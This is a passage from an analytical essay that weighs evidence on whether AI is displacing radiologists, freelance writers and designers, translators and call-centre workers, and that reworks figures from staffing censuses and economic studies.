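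There are so few radiologists that moving them from one group to the other would not change a national estimate. But their case shows that "exposed to AI" in these studies usually means exposed to chatbots.

### Britain: a shortage with frozen posts

British radiology has an even larger estimated shortage, but far less of it appears in job adverts. The Royal College of Radiologists surveys the head of every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS) each year, and all of them replied to the latest survey. Its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall at 32 percent, up from 29 percent in 2024. The current shortfall equals 2,313 full-time consultants, the senior doctors who have finished specialist training.

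The College compares the staff that departments have with the staff they would need to provide safe care within contracted hours. Departments have the equivalent of about 4,860 full-time consultants, including temporary ones, and need about 7,170. The shortfall of 2,313 is 32 percent of the total need. The College is a professional body that campaigns for more radiologists, so it has an interest in defining need generously. It has also refined its method over the years, which makes its estimates from different years difficult to compare.

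A shortage of radiologists can be much larger than the number of long-term vacancies. When an earlier census found the UK short of 1,669 radiologists, only a little over 200 vacancies had been open for a year or more, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology census reveals true scale of staff shortages in U.K*. Other posts may have been vacant for less than a year, but many of the missing radiologists were needed to meet the Royal College of Radiologists' standard, and hospitals had no money to create posts to advertise for them.

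Budgets have since limited hiring more tightly. In 2025, 38 percent of departments reported a recruitment freeze, up from 19 percent in 2024. Some 18 percent had a continuing freeze on new posts, and 12 percent could not fill any post, including vacated ones. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR 2025 census policy briefing England* describes the freezes as a short-term effort to balance budgets. One doctor who passed the specialist examination in March 2025 told the College that hospitals cancelled several positions for lack of money, and that finding a job took until December.

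Despite the hiring freezes, the NHS still had to pay to have the scans read. In 2025 it spent £362 million, enough to pay 3,033 full-time consultants, on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to read the excess scans. The consultant workforce still grew by 4.3 percent that year, but in England the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 9 percent.

AI probably did not cause the weakening in British radiology job adverts in 2025, although 75 percent of departments now use it. In the census, 13 percent of clinical directors whose departments use AI to help interpret images thought it had reduced their workload, 15 percent thought it had increased it, and nearly three-quarters saw no change. These are opinions, and some of the tools were new, but a hospital is unlikely to have cut posts because of software that its department head believes saves no work.

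British doctors also continue to apply to radiology. There were about 11 applicants for each first-year training post in 2025, compared with about four in 2013, and programmes have filled at least 99 percent of those posts every year. The ratio overstates interest in radiology if doctors now apply to more specialties at once, but it rose throughout the decade after Hinton's speech. In Britain, as in the United States, the number of funded training posts limits the supply of new radiologists.

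Comparing AI use and staffing across the four nations of the UK also gives only weak evidence about whether AI is replacing radiologists. Every hospital in Northern Ireland uses AI in radiology, and the permanent consultant workforce there has shrunk since 2020. In Scotland, only 38 percent of health boards use it, and the workforce has grown by about 3 percent a year. But no clinical director in Northern Ireland reported any effect of AI on workload, and both nations have the same 28 percent shortfall.

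## What AI has done to radiologists' workload

A hospital whose radiologists work faster with AI may still need as many of them as before, because the number also depends on how many scans doctors order. In its simplest form,

radiologists needed = (scans per year × working hours per scan) / hours each radiologist works per year.

Working hours per scan are radiologists' total working hours, including phone calls and meetings, divided by the number of scans. Suppose a hospital does 200,000 scans a year, work averages six minutes (0.1 hours) per scan, and each radiologist works 2,000 hours a year. The hospital then needs 200,000 × 0.1 / 2,000 = 10 radiologists.

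Suppose that reading images takes up 36 percent of the job and that AI cuts reading time by 20 percent. The share of working time saved is

0.36 × 0.20 = 0.072,

or 7.2 percent, so the hospital needs 9.28 radiologists for the same scans. But if scans increase by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.072) = 1.078, or about 7.8 percent, it needs ten again. England's complex scans grew by more than that in 2025 alone.

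A new tool reduces reading time once, but demand for scans can grow every year. If scans increase by 3 percent a year, AI has to cut reading time by about 8 percent in the first year to keep the number of radiologists needed steady, and by a little more each year after that.

The example also assumes that the other 64 percent of the job grows in proportion to the number of scans. Calls to surgeons about results probably do, but teaching and staff meetings don't. If none of the other work grew, radiologists could spend all the saved time reading, and the number of scans would have to increase by 25 percent to use it up.

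### How much of the job is reading

The 36 percent figure comes from a study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012. Deena Mousa, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, cites it in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). The figure probably understates the share of time a typical diagnostic radiologist spends reading scans. As a reader points out in a comment under the article, the study counted meals and personal time as part of the day, and much of the remaining time went on teaching and interventional procedures, which many radiologists don't do. Talking to colleagues took up only 17.8 percent. Caseloads have also grown since 2012, presumably leaving less time for anything except reading.

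At the other extreme, Jeff Chang, a radiologist who co-founded the software company Rad AI, says that reporting took up 75 to 80 percent of the day before AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Chang's company sells software that speeds up reporting, so it gains from a high estimate. With the same 20 percent cut in reading time, the choice of share more than doubles the result:

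| Reading as a share of the job | Working time saved | Extra scans that cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 12% | 13.6% |
| 75% | 15% | 17.6% |

### Pulmonary embolism scans in one hospital system

The 20 percent cut is an assumption, and few studies have measured how AI affects radiologists' work in ordinary hospital use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large American academic hospital system introduced the software in stages at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 CT scans from 2012 to 2024 and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports.

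When the software detects a possible clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an alert with the suspicious area highlighted. Radiologists agreed with 84 percent of these alerts, and they agreed with the software on 97 percent of the scans in which it found no clot. They rejected about 30 percent of alerts in the first year but only 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have become less careful about checking it.

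Radiologists' productivity appeared to nearly double after the hospitals adopted AI, from an average of 5.3 of these scans a month per radiologist to 10.4. The total number of scans rose by 16 percent, from 54,150 to 62,915, while the number of radiologists signing reports fell by 39 percent, from 309 to 187.

But the period before AI lasted about 7.4 years and the one with AI at most 5.2, so more radiologists had time to join or leave during the first. The 16 percent figure also understates the growth in scans, because the number of scans per month rose by at least 65 percent (1.16 × 7.4 / 5.2 = 1.65).

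The paper also reports how long the average radiologist was active in reading these scans, which was 1.7 years in both periods. That gives a rough estimate of how many were reading them in any one month:

before AI: 309 × 1.7 / 7.4 ≈ 71

with AI: 187 × 1.7 / 5.2 ≈ 61

By this estimate, the group of radiologists shrank by about 14 percent, so most of the near-doubling in scans per radiologist came from growth in scans. AI may have helped them cope, but the growth started long before the first sites installed the software in August 2019. Monthly scans rose from about 300 in 2013 to 900 in 2020.

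Even the fall from 71 to 61 doesn't show the hospitals employed fewer radiologists. Ten scans a month is a tiny part of a radiologist's workload, so managers could have given these scans to fewer radiologists and assigned the rest other work. Emergency departments ordered 56 percent of the scans before AI and 75 percent afterwards, which may have shifted the work towards radiologists who cover emergencies. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues list changes in the workforce and in staffing among the possible explanations and leave causal estimates to later work.

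The paper's evidence on speed is also indirect. The average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours, but that includes waiting for the scan, so it is a poor measure of how long a radiologist spends reading. The paper suggests that the software may have helped by putting urgent cases first. For the typical radiologist, however, 99.7 percent of alerts arrived after the scan was already open.

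They also describe patient mortality as roughly unchanged, which is true of deaths within a year. But deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 percent of patients, more than chance would easily explain. The pandemic and the larger share of emergency patients are likelier causes than AI, but we can't conclude from these figures that radiologists took on more scans without any harm to patients.

### Chest scans at two Beijing hospitals

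*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring reading time. It covers 185,044 CT reports and measures the time from when a junior radiologist opened the images to when they submitted the first draft. In January 2019, Beijing Anzhen Hospital introduced software that finds and measures lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer. Tsinghua Changgung Hospital introduced a similar program in June 2021.

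The difference-in-differences analysis compares chest scans, which the software analyses, with scans of the head, abdomen and other areas, which it doesn't. The same 74 radiologists drafted both kinds of report, so a general change in how busy they were should affect both.

| Minutes to draft a report | Before AI | First year with AI | Second year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest scans | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
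| Anzhen, other scans | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Changgung, chest scans | 6.09 | 7.18 | no data |
| Changgung, other scans | 7.70 | 7.90 | no data |

By the second year, Anzhen's radiologists had cut the time they took to draft a chest report by 2.59 minutes, or 28 percent, while their other reports took 0.03 minutes longer. The difference is 2.62 minutes, close to the published estimate of 2.66. At Changgung, chest reports became 0.90 minutes slower relative to the others, but the margin of error runs from 0.28 minutes faster to 2.08 minutes slower. Liu, Wu and colleagues think Changgung's radiologists, who were less experienced than Anzhen's, spent extra time checking the software's findings. There are no second-year data to show whether they later caught up.

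The paper reports that AI added 0.86 minutes per report across the two hospitals, but this is probably an artefact of a change in each hospital's share of the chest reports. Anzhen supplied 21 percent of them before AI and 75 percent afterwards, and its chest reports already took about three minutes longer than Changgung's before AI. That shift alone would raise the average time per chest report by about 1.7 minutes (0.54 × 3.13), even if every radiologist had kept the same pace. The model controls for each hospital's overall speed, but apparently not for its speed on chest scans.

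Anzhen's result is good evidence that AI can save radiologists time, although the pandemic makes head and abdominal scans an imperfect comparison for chest scans in the second year. Liu, Wu and colleagues estimate that a radiologist who reads more than 50 scans a day would save two hours. That would require all 50 to be chest CTs, but chest scans made up about 46 percent of Anzhen's reports in the study after the software arrived, so the saving would be about one hour. The study did not time the senior radiologist's review of each draft.

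### Finding abnormalities and writing reports

Software that marks possible abnormalities can create work as well as save it. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News that such tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to sort true detections from false ones. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a large radiology practice in Michigan, described the same problem in Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." Both doctors favour AI in general, which makes their complaint more credible.

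Programs that help write the report may save more time. Rad AI says its software, which turns a radiologist's dictated findings into a summary, saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. That is 11 percent of working time, and a 12.5 percent increase in scans would fill the time saved. Cognita's software drafts a whole report from a chest X-ray. The company's preliminary data, which cover only chest X-rays, show an 18 percent gain in efficiency (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*).

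Software that drafts reports straight from the image is also too new to explain much about hiring. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave "breakthrough" status to Cognita's program in March 2026 and to one from Aidoc by June. Harrison.ai's program had it by late November, as the company announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026). This status speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

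Hospitals with backlogs may first use any time these programs save to shorten the wait for reports, without cutting jobs. Reports on outpatient scans took more than twice as long to arrive in 2023 as in 2014, according to a study cited in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

### Why so little reading has disappeared

Mousa gives three reasons why radiologists have kept their jobs: AI performs worse in hospitals than in tests, regulators and insurers discourage using AI to read scans without a doctor, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work.

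The evidence on performance is strongest for older and narrower products. Most programs look for one condition in one kind of scan. About 60 percent are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when a program analyses images from a new hospital. Among products from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested on data from only one hospital. A radiologist told Mousa that one program mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they create.

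Mousa's main historical example is computer-aided detection, early software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). It did well in trials, but researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that clinics using it performed 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

Newer software has done much better. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. When AI read the mammograms first, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do, and screening found 29 percent more cancers without more false alarms. In breast screening, poor software performance in practice no longer explains why radiologists do most of the reading.

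American clinics would not see the same reduction in readings as Sweden, however. Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, while American clinics usually rely on one. If each Swedish mammogram was read twice before AI, a 44 percent cut leaves 1.12 readings per mammogram, more than the one usual in American clinics without AI.

Regulation limits how much of radiologists' work AI can take over. The FDA requires the maker of software that assists a doctor to show only that the software matches products already on the market, and a doctor must still read the scan and sign the report. The maker of software that works alone must also show that it will reject any image it can't handle, such as a blurred one.

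IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few programs the FDA has cleared to work alone. It may examine only adults not already diagnosed with the disease, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. A company that retrains its model also needs new approval, so products in use tend to lag behind the best available AI.

The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, 76 percent of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its guidance for some programs that summarise a radiologist's written findings. Software that analyses images directly is still a regulated medical device, as Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute explains in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

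Liability can keep a doctor involved even after a regulator has approved autonomous software. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of malpractice payouts in the United States, and one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Mousa reports that many insurers therefore cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and that one of them, Berkley, has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR addresses this problem by promising to compensate clinics for the program's errors if they follow the instructions on its label.

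Fear of lawsuits also leads doctors to order more scans. Researchers and consultants interviewed by Issue Number One said that emergency doctors who are short of time, or worried about missing something, often find it easier to order a scan than to do a full examination. The same legal risk can also require a radiologist to sign off on each scan.

Payment rules have also affected adoption, but they can lead radiologists to use a tool whether or not it reduces their work. In 2001, Medicare began paying an extra $7 per screening mammogram for computer-aided detection. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms despite its poor results. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

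*FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools* (Yesil, 2026) reports that hospitals can now bill Medicare for AI that searches existing chest CTs for lung nodules and calcium in the heart's arteries. This software may catch disease early, but it also creates a new task. A radiologist has to review each nodule it finds, and the patient may need another scan.

### What happened after film

Mousa's argument also relies on demand. When a task becomes cheaper or faster, people may ask for so much more of it that the total work grows, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Radiology's best-known example is the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s.

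Doctors then got their results much sooner. The median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 to 38 hours for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 hours for patients admitted to hospital. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent. Doctor visits didn't increase as much, so doctors were ordering more scans per visit. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common.

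By the workload formula, a 60 percent increase in scans would more than offset Vancouver General Hospital's 27 percent gain in output for X-rays, but not its 98 percent gain for CT. This comparison is rough because the gains come from one Canadian hospital, while the 60 percent covers every kind of scan in the United States. Faster scanners also encouraged doctors to order more scans, so the replacement of film doesn't account for the whole increase.

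Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs in the change. But the slump of the early 2010s suggests that protection may last only while doctors keep finding new uses for scans and insurers keep paying for them.

### How many radiologists use AI

Estimates of how many American radiologists use AI depend on what counts as use. Mousa cites a 2024 investigation that put the share who use it at all in their practice at 48 percent, while Issue Number One says about 30 percent used it in their routine clinical work in 2025. A radiologist who tries a fracture detector now and then would count only toward the first figure, so the lower figure for 2025 probably doesn't mean that use has fallen.

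Surveys of workplaces, such as the British census, give even higher numbers because a department counts as a user if it uses just one program on one type of scan.

Installing an AI program evidently doesn't ensure that all radiologists use it in the same way, and some may not look at it. In the pulmonary embolism study, the typical radiologist moved the cursor over the highlighted image in only 32 percent of alerts, though some may have seen enough without doing so.

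Satisfaction with AI is also modest. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 46 percent of radiologists said AI's overall accuracy met their expectations, although 70 percent viewed the tools positively. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, 19 percent of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

If 30 percent of the country's 38,306 radiologists use AI routinely and each saves 7.2 percent of their working time, the profession saves about 2.2 percent, equal to the work of roughly 830 radiologists. This rough estimate is probably too high because it assumes that AI speeds up every scan those users read, while most programs cover only a few conditions. An increase of about 2.2 percent in the number of scans would cancel the time saved.

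### Reading without a radiologist

AI would reduce the need for radiologists much more if some scans required no human reading. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, argued for this at a panel on 25 March 2026. He said the hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Under his proposal, AI would read mammograms first, and radiologists would check only those it found abnormal. Sandra Scott, who heads a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, called the idea a "game-changer".

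David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of the city, told the same panel that the network's AI was "actually better than human beings", though Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the remark to Katz. Lubarsky said that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

That number sounds better than it is, because very few women who are screened have cancer. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer, a program that reported every mammogram as normal would be wrong only 50 times. A program that missed 3 of the cancers would have missed 6 percent of them. Lubarsky's figure doesn't include how many cancers radiologists miss in similar women, so we can't tell from it whether the program does better.

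Radiologists objected. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that having AI read images alone would immediately harm and kill patients. Jack Brunner, radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Doctors Council (2026), the union representing doctors in Katz's hospitals, also protested. Both sides have something to gain, since hospital executives want to save on salaries and radiologists want to keep their jobs.

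Suhail's warning is hard to reconcile with the Swedish results if it covers breast screening, where the evidence for AI is strongest. It is more persuasive for the many kinds of scan that few AI products cover. Katz's remarks show that a large employer would like to hire fewer radiologists if the rules changed, but not that it has done so.

Some companies are trying to raise productivity without waiting for new rules. Here & Now's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes "AI-native" radiology practices, which say AI makes their radiologists more efficient. If they are right, they should be able to read more scans per radiologist than their competitors. But faster practices may also win more contracts and hire more people, which a comparison of scans per radiologist alone would not show.

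Europe has gone further in letting AI read scans alone. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced a CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union, for software used in organised breast screening. The software can report a clearly normal mammogram without a radiologist seeing it (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). All other mammograms still go to at least one radiologist (Pixel Magazine, 2026, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*).

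Vara estimates that about 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, but the software won't clear all of those, because some normal ones look doubtful. Screening programmes also have to decide whether to use it this way. The certificate came too late to affect the job listings and vacancy figures of 2025 or early 2026.

Still, having AI clear some mammograms without a radiologist could save much more work than using it to speed up reading. If two radiologists read each of 100 mammograms, they do 200 readings. If AI clears half of the mammograms and the rest still get two readings each, 100 readings remain. That would halve the work of radiologists who read only screening mammograms. In a hospital where such mammograms take up 5 percent of radiologists' time, it would save 2.5 percent of their time.

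## Freelance writing, translation and call centres

If AI replaces people anywhere, the loss of work should appear early on freelance platforms, where businesses advertise small jobs and freelancers bid for them. A shop owner who needs 50 product descriptions can use ChatGPT instead of hiring a writer that same afternoon, while a hospital that wants software to read scans without a doctor needs a regulator's approval and an insurer willing to cover the errors. Freelance platforms record many decisions like the shop owner's, so the loss should also be easier to trace to its cause.

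### Writing jobs after ChatGPT

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) collected the job posts on a large, unnamed global platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped the posts by the skills employers asked for and analysed 1.2 million that offered a fixed price. Their exposed group consisted of writing, engineering, and software, app and web development. They compared these with data entry, audio services and video services, which score lower on Felten, Raj and Seamans's index of exposure to language models.

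In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, job posts in the exposed group fell 21 percent more than those in the comparison group. Relative to the comparison group, posts fell 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software and 10 percent for engineering. The version published in Management Science (2025) has the same overall figure.

Posts also fell in the comparison group, by about 21 percent for data entry but only 7 percent for audio and video work, so the result depends on which of these is the benchmark. (These averages weight 61 countries equally.) The last two columns of the table below show the calculation redone from the paper's before-and-after averages.

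| Job type | Change in posts | Relative to all three comparison types (published) | Relative to data entry only | Relative to audio and video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −39% | −30% | −22% | −34% |
| Software, apps and websites | −30% | −21% | −11% | −25% |
| Engineering | −21% | −10% | 0% | −16% |

Data entry is the fairer benchmark if small businesses were cutting back on cheap routine work in general, but audio and video work is fairer if ChatGPT was already replacing some data entry. Writing lost at least a fifth of its posts with either benchmark, but the engineering result disappears when data entry is used. The study compares only six types of work, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

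Employers who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release raised their maximum budgets for exposed work by about 6 percent relative to other work, and each post drew about 9 percent more bids. Perhaps employers had started using ChatGPT for the simplest jobs, leaving more freelancers to compete for each remaining job.

### Designers and the image generators

Programs that generate images from text reached the public a few months before ChatGPT. Demirci and colleagues date their arrival to 20 July 2022 and find that over the following year, posts for graphic design fell 18 percent and posts for 3D modelling fell 16 percent, relative to the same comparison group. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT could have contributed, as posts for the two types of work together were down about 13 percent by the end of November 2022.

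The fall in 3D modelling is hard to explain by AI alone, because the image generators of 2022 produced flat pictures, which are no use to a client who needs a model to print or animate. Some clients may have wanted only a realistic picture of an object, but the fall was almost as large as the one in graphic design, which suggests that something besides AI was also reducing demand for visual work. One of the paper's four statistical methods shows no clear fall in 3D modelling.

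### How much work each freelancer lost

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied freelancers' work histories rather than job postings. They downloaded the histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, and compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, relative to the others. The corresponding declines for designers and artists after April 2022 were 2.1 and 5.2 percent.

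These losses look tiny beside a 30 percent fall in writing posts, but the 2 percent is misleading. Hui and colleagues used a transformation similar to a logarithm that allows zeros, and most freelancers had no new job in a typical month. The result is an average change across everyone, including the many who would have had no job anyway. Their other estimates give a better idea of the size. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 10 percent of its earlier level, and writers who did get work took on about 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together,

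0.90 × 0.953 = 0.858,

which is about 14 percent fewer jobs. The true loss may be larger, because the sample includes only freelancers whose profiles were still active in April 2023. Anyone who had given up and closed an account by then is missing.

Good ratings and long experience did not protect freelancers, and those with the highest past earnings may have lost more than others. Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers gained more from using AI themselves, or that clients were keener to avoid the best freelancers' higher prices. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

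### Could the downturn have done this?

An economic downturn could produce the same numbers only if it reduced demand for graphic designers from the summer of 2022 and for writers from December, while hardly affecting video editors, which would be unusual. The comparison is also within one platform, where changes in fees or in the number of visitors affect every type of work.

AI's effect is also easier to isolate in freelance postings because they respond quickly. Most jobs on these platforms are short, so a client who no longer needs a writer doesn't advertise again. A company with permanent writers has to dismiss them or wait for them to leave, and by then interest rates and other conditions may have changed. Brookings adds that a permanent job usually combines many tasks, such as meetings and dealing with clients, and AI may be able to do only some of them. Freelance posts are often for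 a single piece of work.

Both research teams tested for other causes. The monthly gap between exposed and comparison posts stayed close to zero before ChatGPT's release and widened afterwards. Demirci and colleagues found no effect when they treated a different date as the release date. Hui and colleagues compared freelancers' results with their own results in the same months a year earlier, which rules out an ordinary seasonal lull.

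These tests have limits. Demirci and colleagues left out social media marketing, search engine optimisation and statistical analysis because posts for these were already following a different trend before ChatGPT. Adding them back barely changes the estimate, but it's still evidence that posts for different types of work on one platform don't always rise and fall together. Start-ups that lost their funding when interest rates rose might well have cancelled a new website and its text before data entry. The designers' losses are weaker evidence than the writers' because the April 2022 date that Hui and colleagues use for image generators is a month after the Federal Reserve's first rate rise, and they have only the first few months of 2022 for comparison.

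A missing post also doesn't show where the work went. The client may have used ChatGPT, or given the task to an employee who used it, in which case a person still does part of the work. The client may also have hired a writer directly to avoid the platform's fees, and AI may have played no part in that decision. Hui and colleagues cite research from 2017 which found that few freelancers use several platforms and that employers seldom switch between online and offline hiring, but it is little evidence of whether clients now bring writing in-house.

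### Later results from the platforms

The 2023 data cover early versions of ChatGPT, and later studies found falls of a similar size or larger. In a September 2025 review of the research, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the fall in demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation at 20 to 50 percent. Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025), who divided freelance work into much narrower skills, found about 24 percent fewer posts for work ChatGPT could largely take over, compared with other work, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*. Posts for writing "about us" pages and real-estate text fell by more than half, while posts for machine learning and chatbot development rose.

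It's hard to see why higher interest rates would reduce demand for "about us" pages in particular, so the fall in demand for them is good evidence that AI had an effect. Real-estate writing is weaker evidence, because higher mortgage rates reduce house sales, and estate agents with fewer houses to sell need fewer descriptions.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Teutloff and colleagues found more demand for skilled freelancers in work that complements AI, such as machine learning, but less for novices in the same fields. Among the jobs AI could replace, demand fell most for the shortest ones.

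The newest figures come from OpenAI and Upwork. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares the mix of work people do in ChatGPT with the mix clients advertise on Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Content writing's share of all posts then fell by nearly a third, from 1.84 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.27 percent in the first half of 2026. Upwork earns money from freelancers' work, so it has little reason to exaggerate the decline.

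Chin and colleagues also checked whether the categories of work most common in ChatGPT had lost share on Upwork. Of 63 categories, 43 fitted this pattern. Chance alone would give about 32, so there is a link, but it is weak. Six categories gained share although people used ChatGPT heavily for them, and 14 lost share although people didn't use it heavily for them. The comparison starts in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it misses the first fall that Demirci and colleagues measured. Chin and colleagues describe the changes but don't claim that AI caused them.

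Data entry and transcription also lost share in the year to the first half of 2026, falling from 1.39 to 1.09 percent of posts. Data entry is now a doubtful benchmark, even if it was a good one in 2023.

### Translators and Google Translate

Translators have faced competition from software for much longer than other writers, so Demirci and colleagues left them out. Google Translate began in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, economists at Oxford, compared parts of the United States that adopted it at different speeds.

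The study compared the growth of translator employment with local interest in Google Translate across 695 local labour markets covering the country. Increases in use were associated with fewer jobs for translators and interpreters. A national recession or a change in interest rates affects all 695 markets, so it can't by itself explain why translators did worse where people used the software more. In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023, or roughly 2,200 a year.

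The main difficulty is that areas use Google Translate for reasons that also affect translators' work. A city with many new immigrants needs more interpreters and probably uses the app more too, which would hide some of the harm. A town might use the app because it has few translators, which would exaggerate the harm. To deal with this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much an area uses the app but has no other connection with translators' jobs. The method is reliable only if there is no other connection. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

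The national total is less certain than the local comparison. The comparison shows how much worse translators did in areas where use of machine translation was high than in areas where it was low. But every area used it to some extent, so estimating how many jobs the country would have without it requires an assumption. Translators can also work for clients anywhere. If a company in Chicago starts using the software and drops a translator in rural Maine, the loss appears in an area where use may be low, and the comparison understates the damage.

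The 28,000 figure refers to jobs that were never added, not to dismissals. US employment of translators and interpreters grew by 49.4 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to Michigan Public (2024). The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* is gloomier, reporting that growth nearly stopped around 2010, pay began to fall relative to the average, and the number of translators has more recently declined. Estimates for such a small occupation vary a lot between sources, and many translators are self-employed and hard to count.

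In areas that used machine translation heavily, the number of job adverts asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese also fell significantly, though less in IT and engineering. Most of these adverts were presumably for jobs such as sales or nursing, where a second language is one requirement among several. Employers may have hired just as many people but stopped asking for the language, so the fall doesn't mean that jobs disappeared.

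Google introduced much better translation, based on neural networks, for some languages before others. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* reports that on a freelance platform, paid translation jobs fell considerably for the languages that had the new system, with larger losses in standardised texts than in creative ones. Interest rates can't easily explain this result, because they don't depend on the language being translated.

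### Call centres

The evidence for an AI effect is much weaker for call centres than for product descriptions. Call centres seem almost as easy to automate, because chatbots can answer routine questions at any hour. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, puts global employment in call centres 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since 2009.

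The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But the peak came 13 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first yearly fall apparently came in the second half of 2024. The delay is plausible if companies had to build chatbots and wait for outsourcing contracts to expire, but other causes could also have contributed in that time. Companies may have hired extra staff during the pandemic boom in online shopping and let them go later, and customers can now change bookings or track parcels in apps that don't use generative AI.

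Revelio Labs compared call-centre employment with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew in line before ChatGPT, but afterwards call-centre employment stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. A general slowdown would have hurt both. Still, the comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of apps, or of Western clients moving their calls to another country.

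In the Philippines, a major centre of the industry, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 3.7 percent, bringing the total to 1.68 million. These figures come from the industry's association and appear in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The category is broader than call centres, so the growth may have come partly from back-office work.

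Both sets of figures can be right if companies in rich countries are closing their own call centres and sending some of the work to Manila. Revelio may also overstate the global decline, because it builds its headcounts largely from online career profiles. If Filipino agents are less likely than American ones to have such profiles, a job that moves from Ohio to Manila can look like a lost job.

AI could even be encouraging companies to move call-centre work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. In that case AI would reduce call-centre jobs in one country and add them in another, and neither country's job total would measure how much work AI had replaced.

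As with radiologists, AI could be reducing demand for call-centre workers even while their number grows. In a study published in 2025, customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. At that pace, a centre needs 13 percent fewer hours (1 − 1/1.15) to resolve the same number of problems. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the old target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, far above the recent rate. Proposals in Washington to discourage companies from sending calls abroad could also be holding back hiring.

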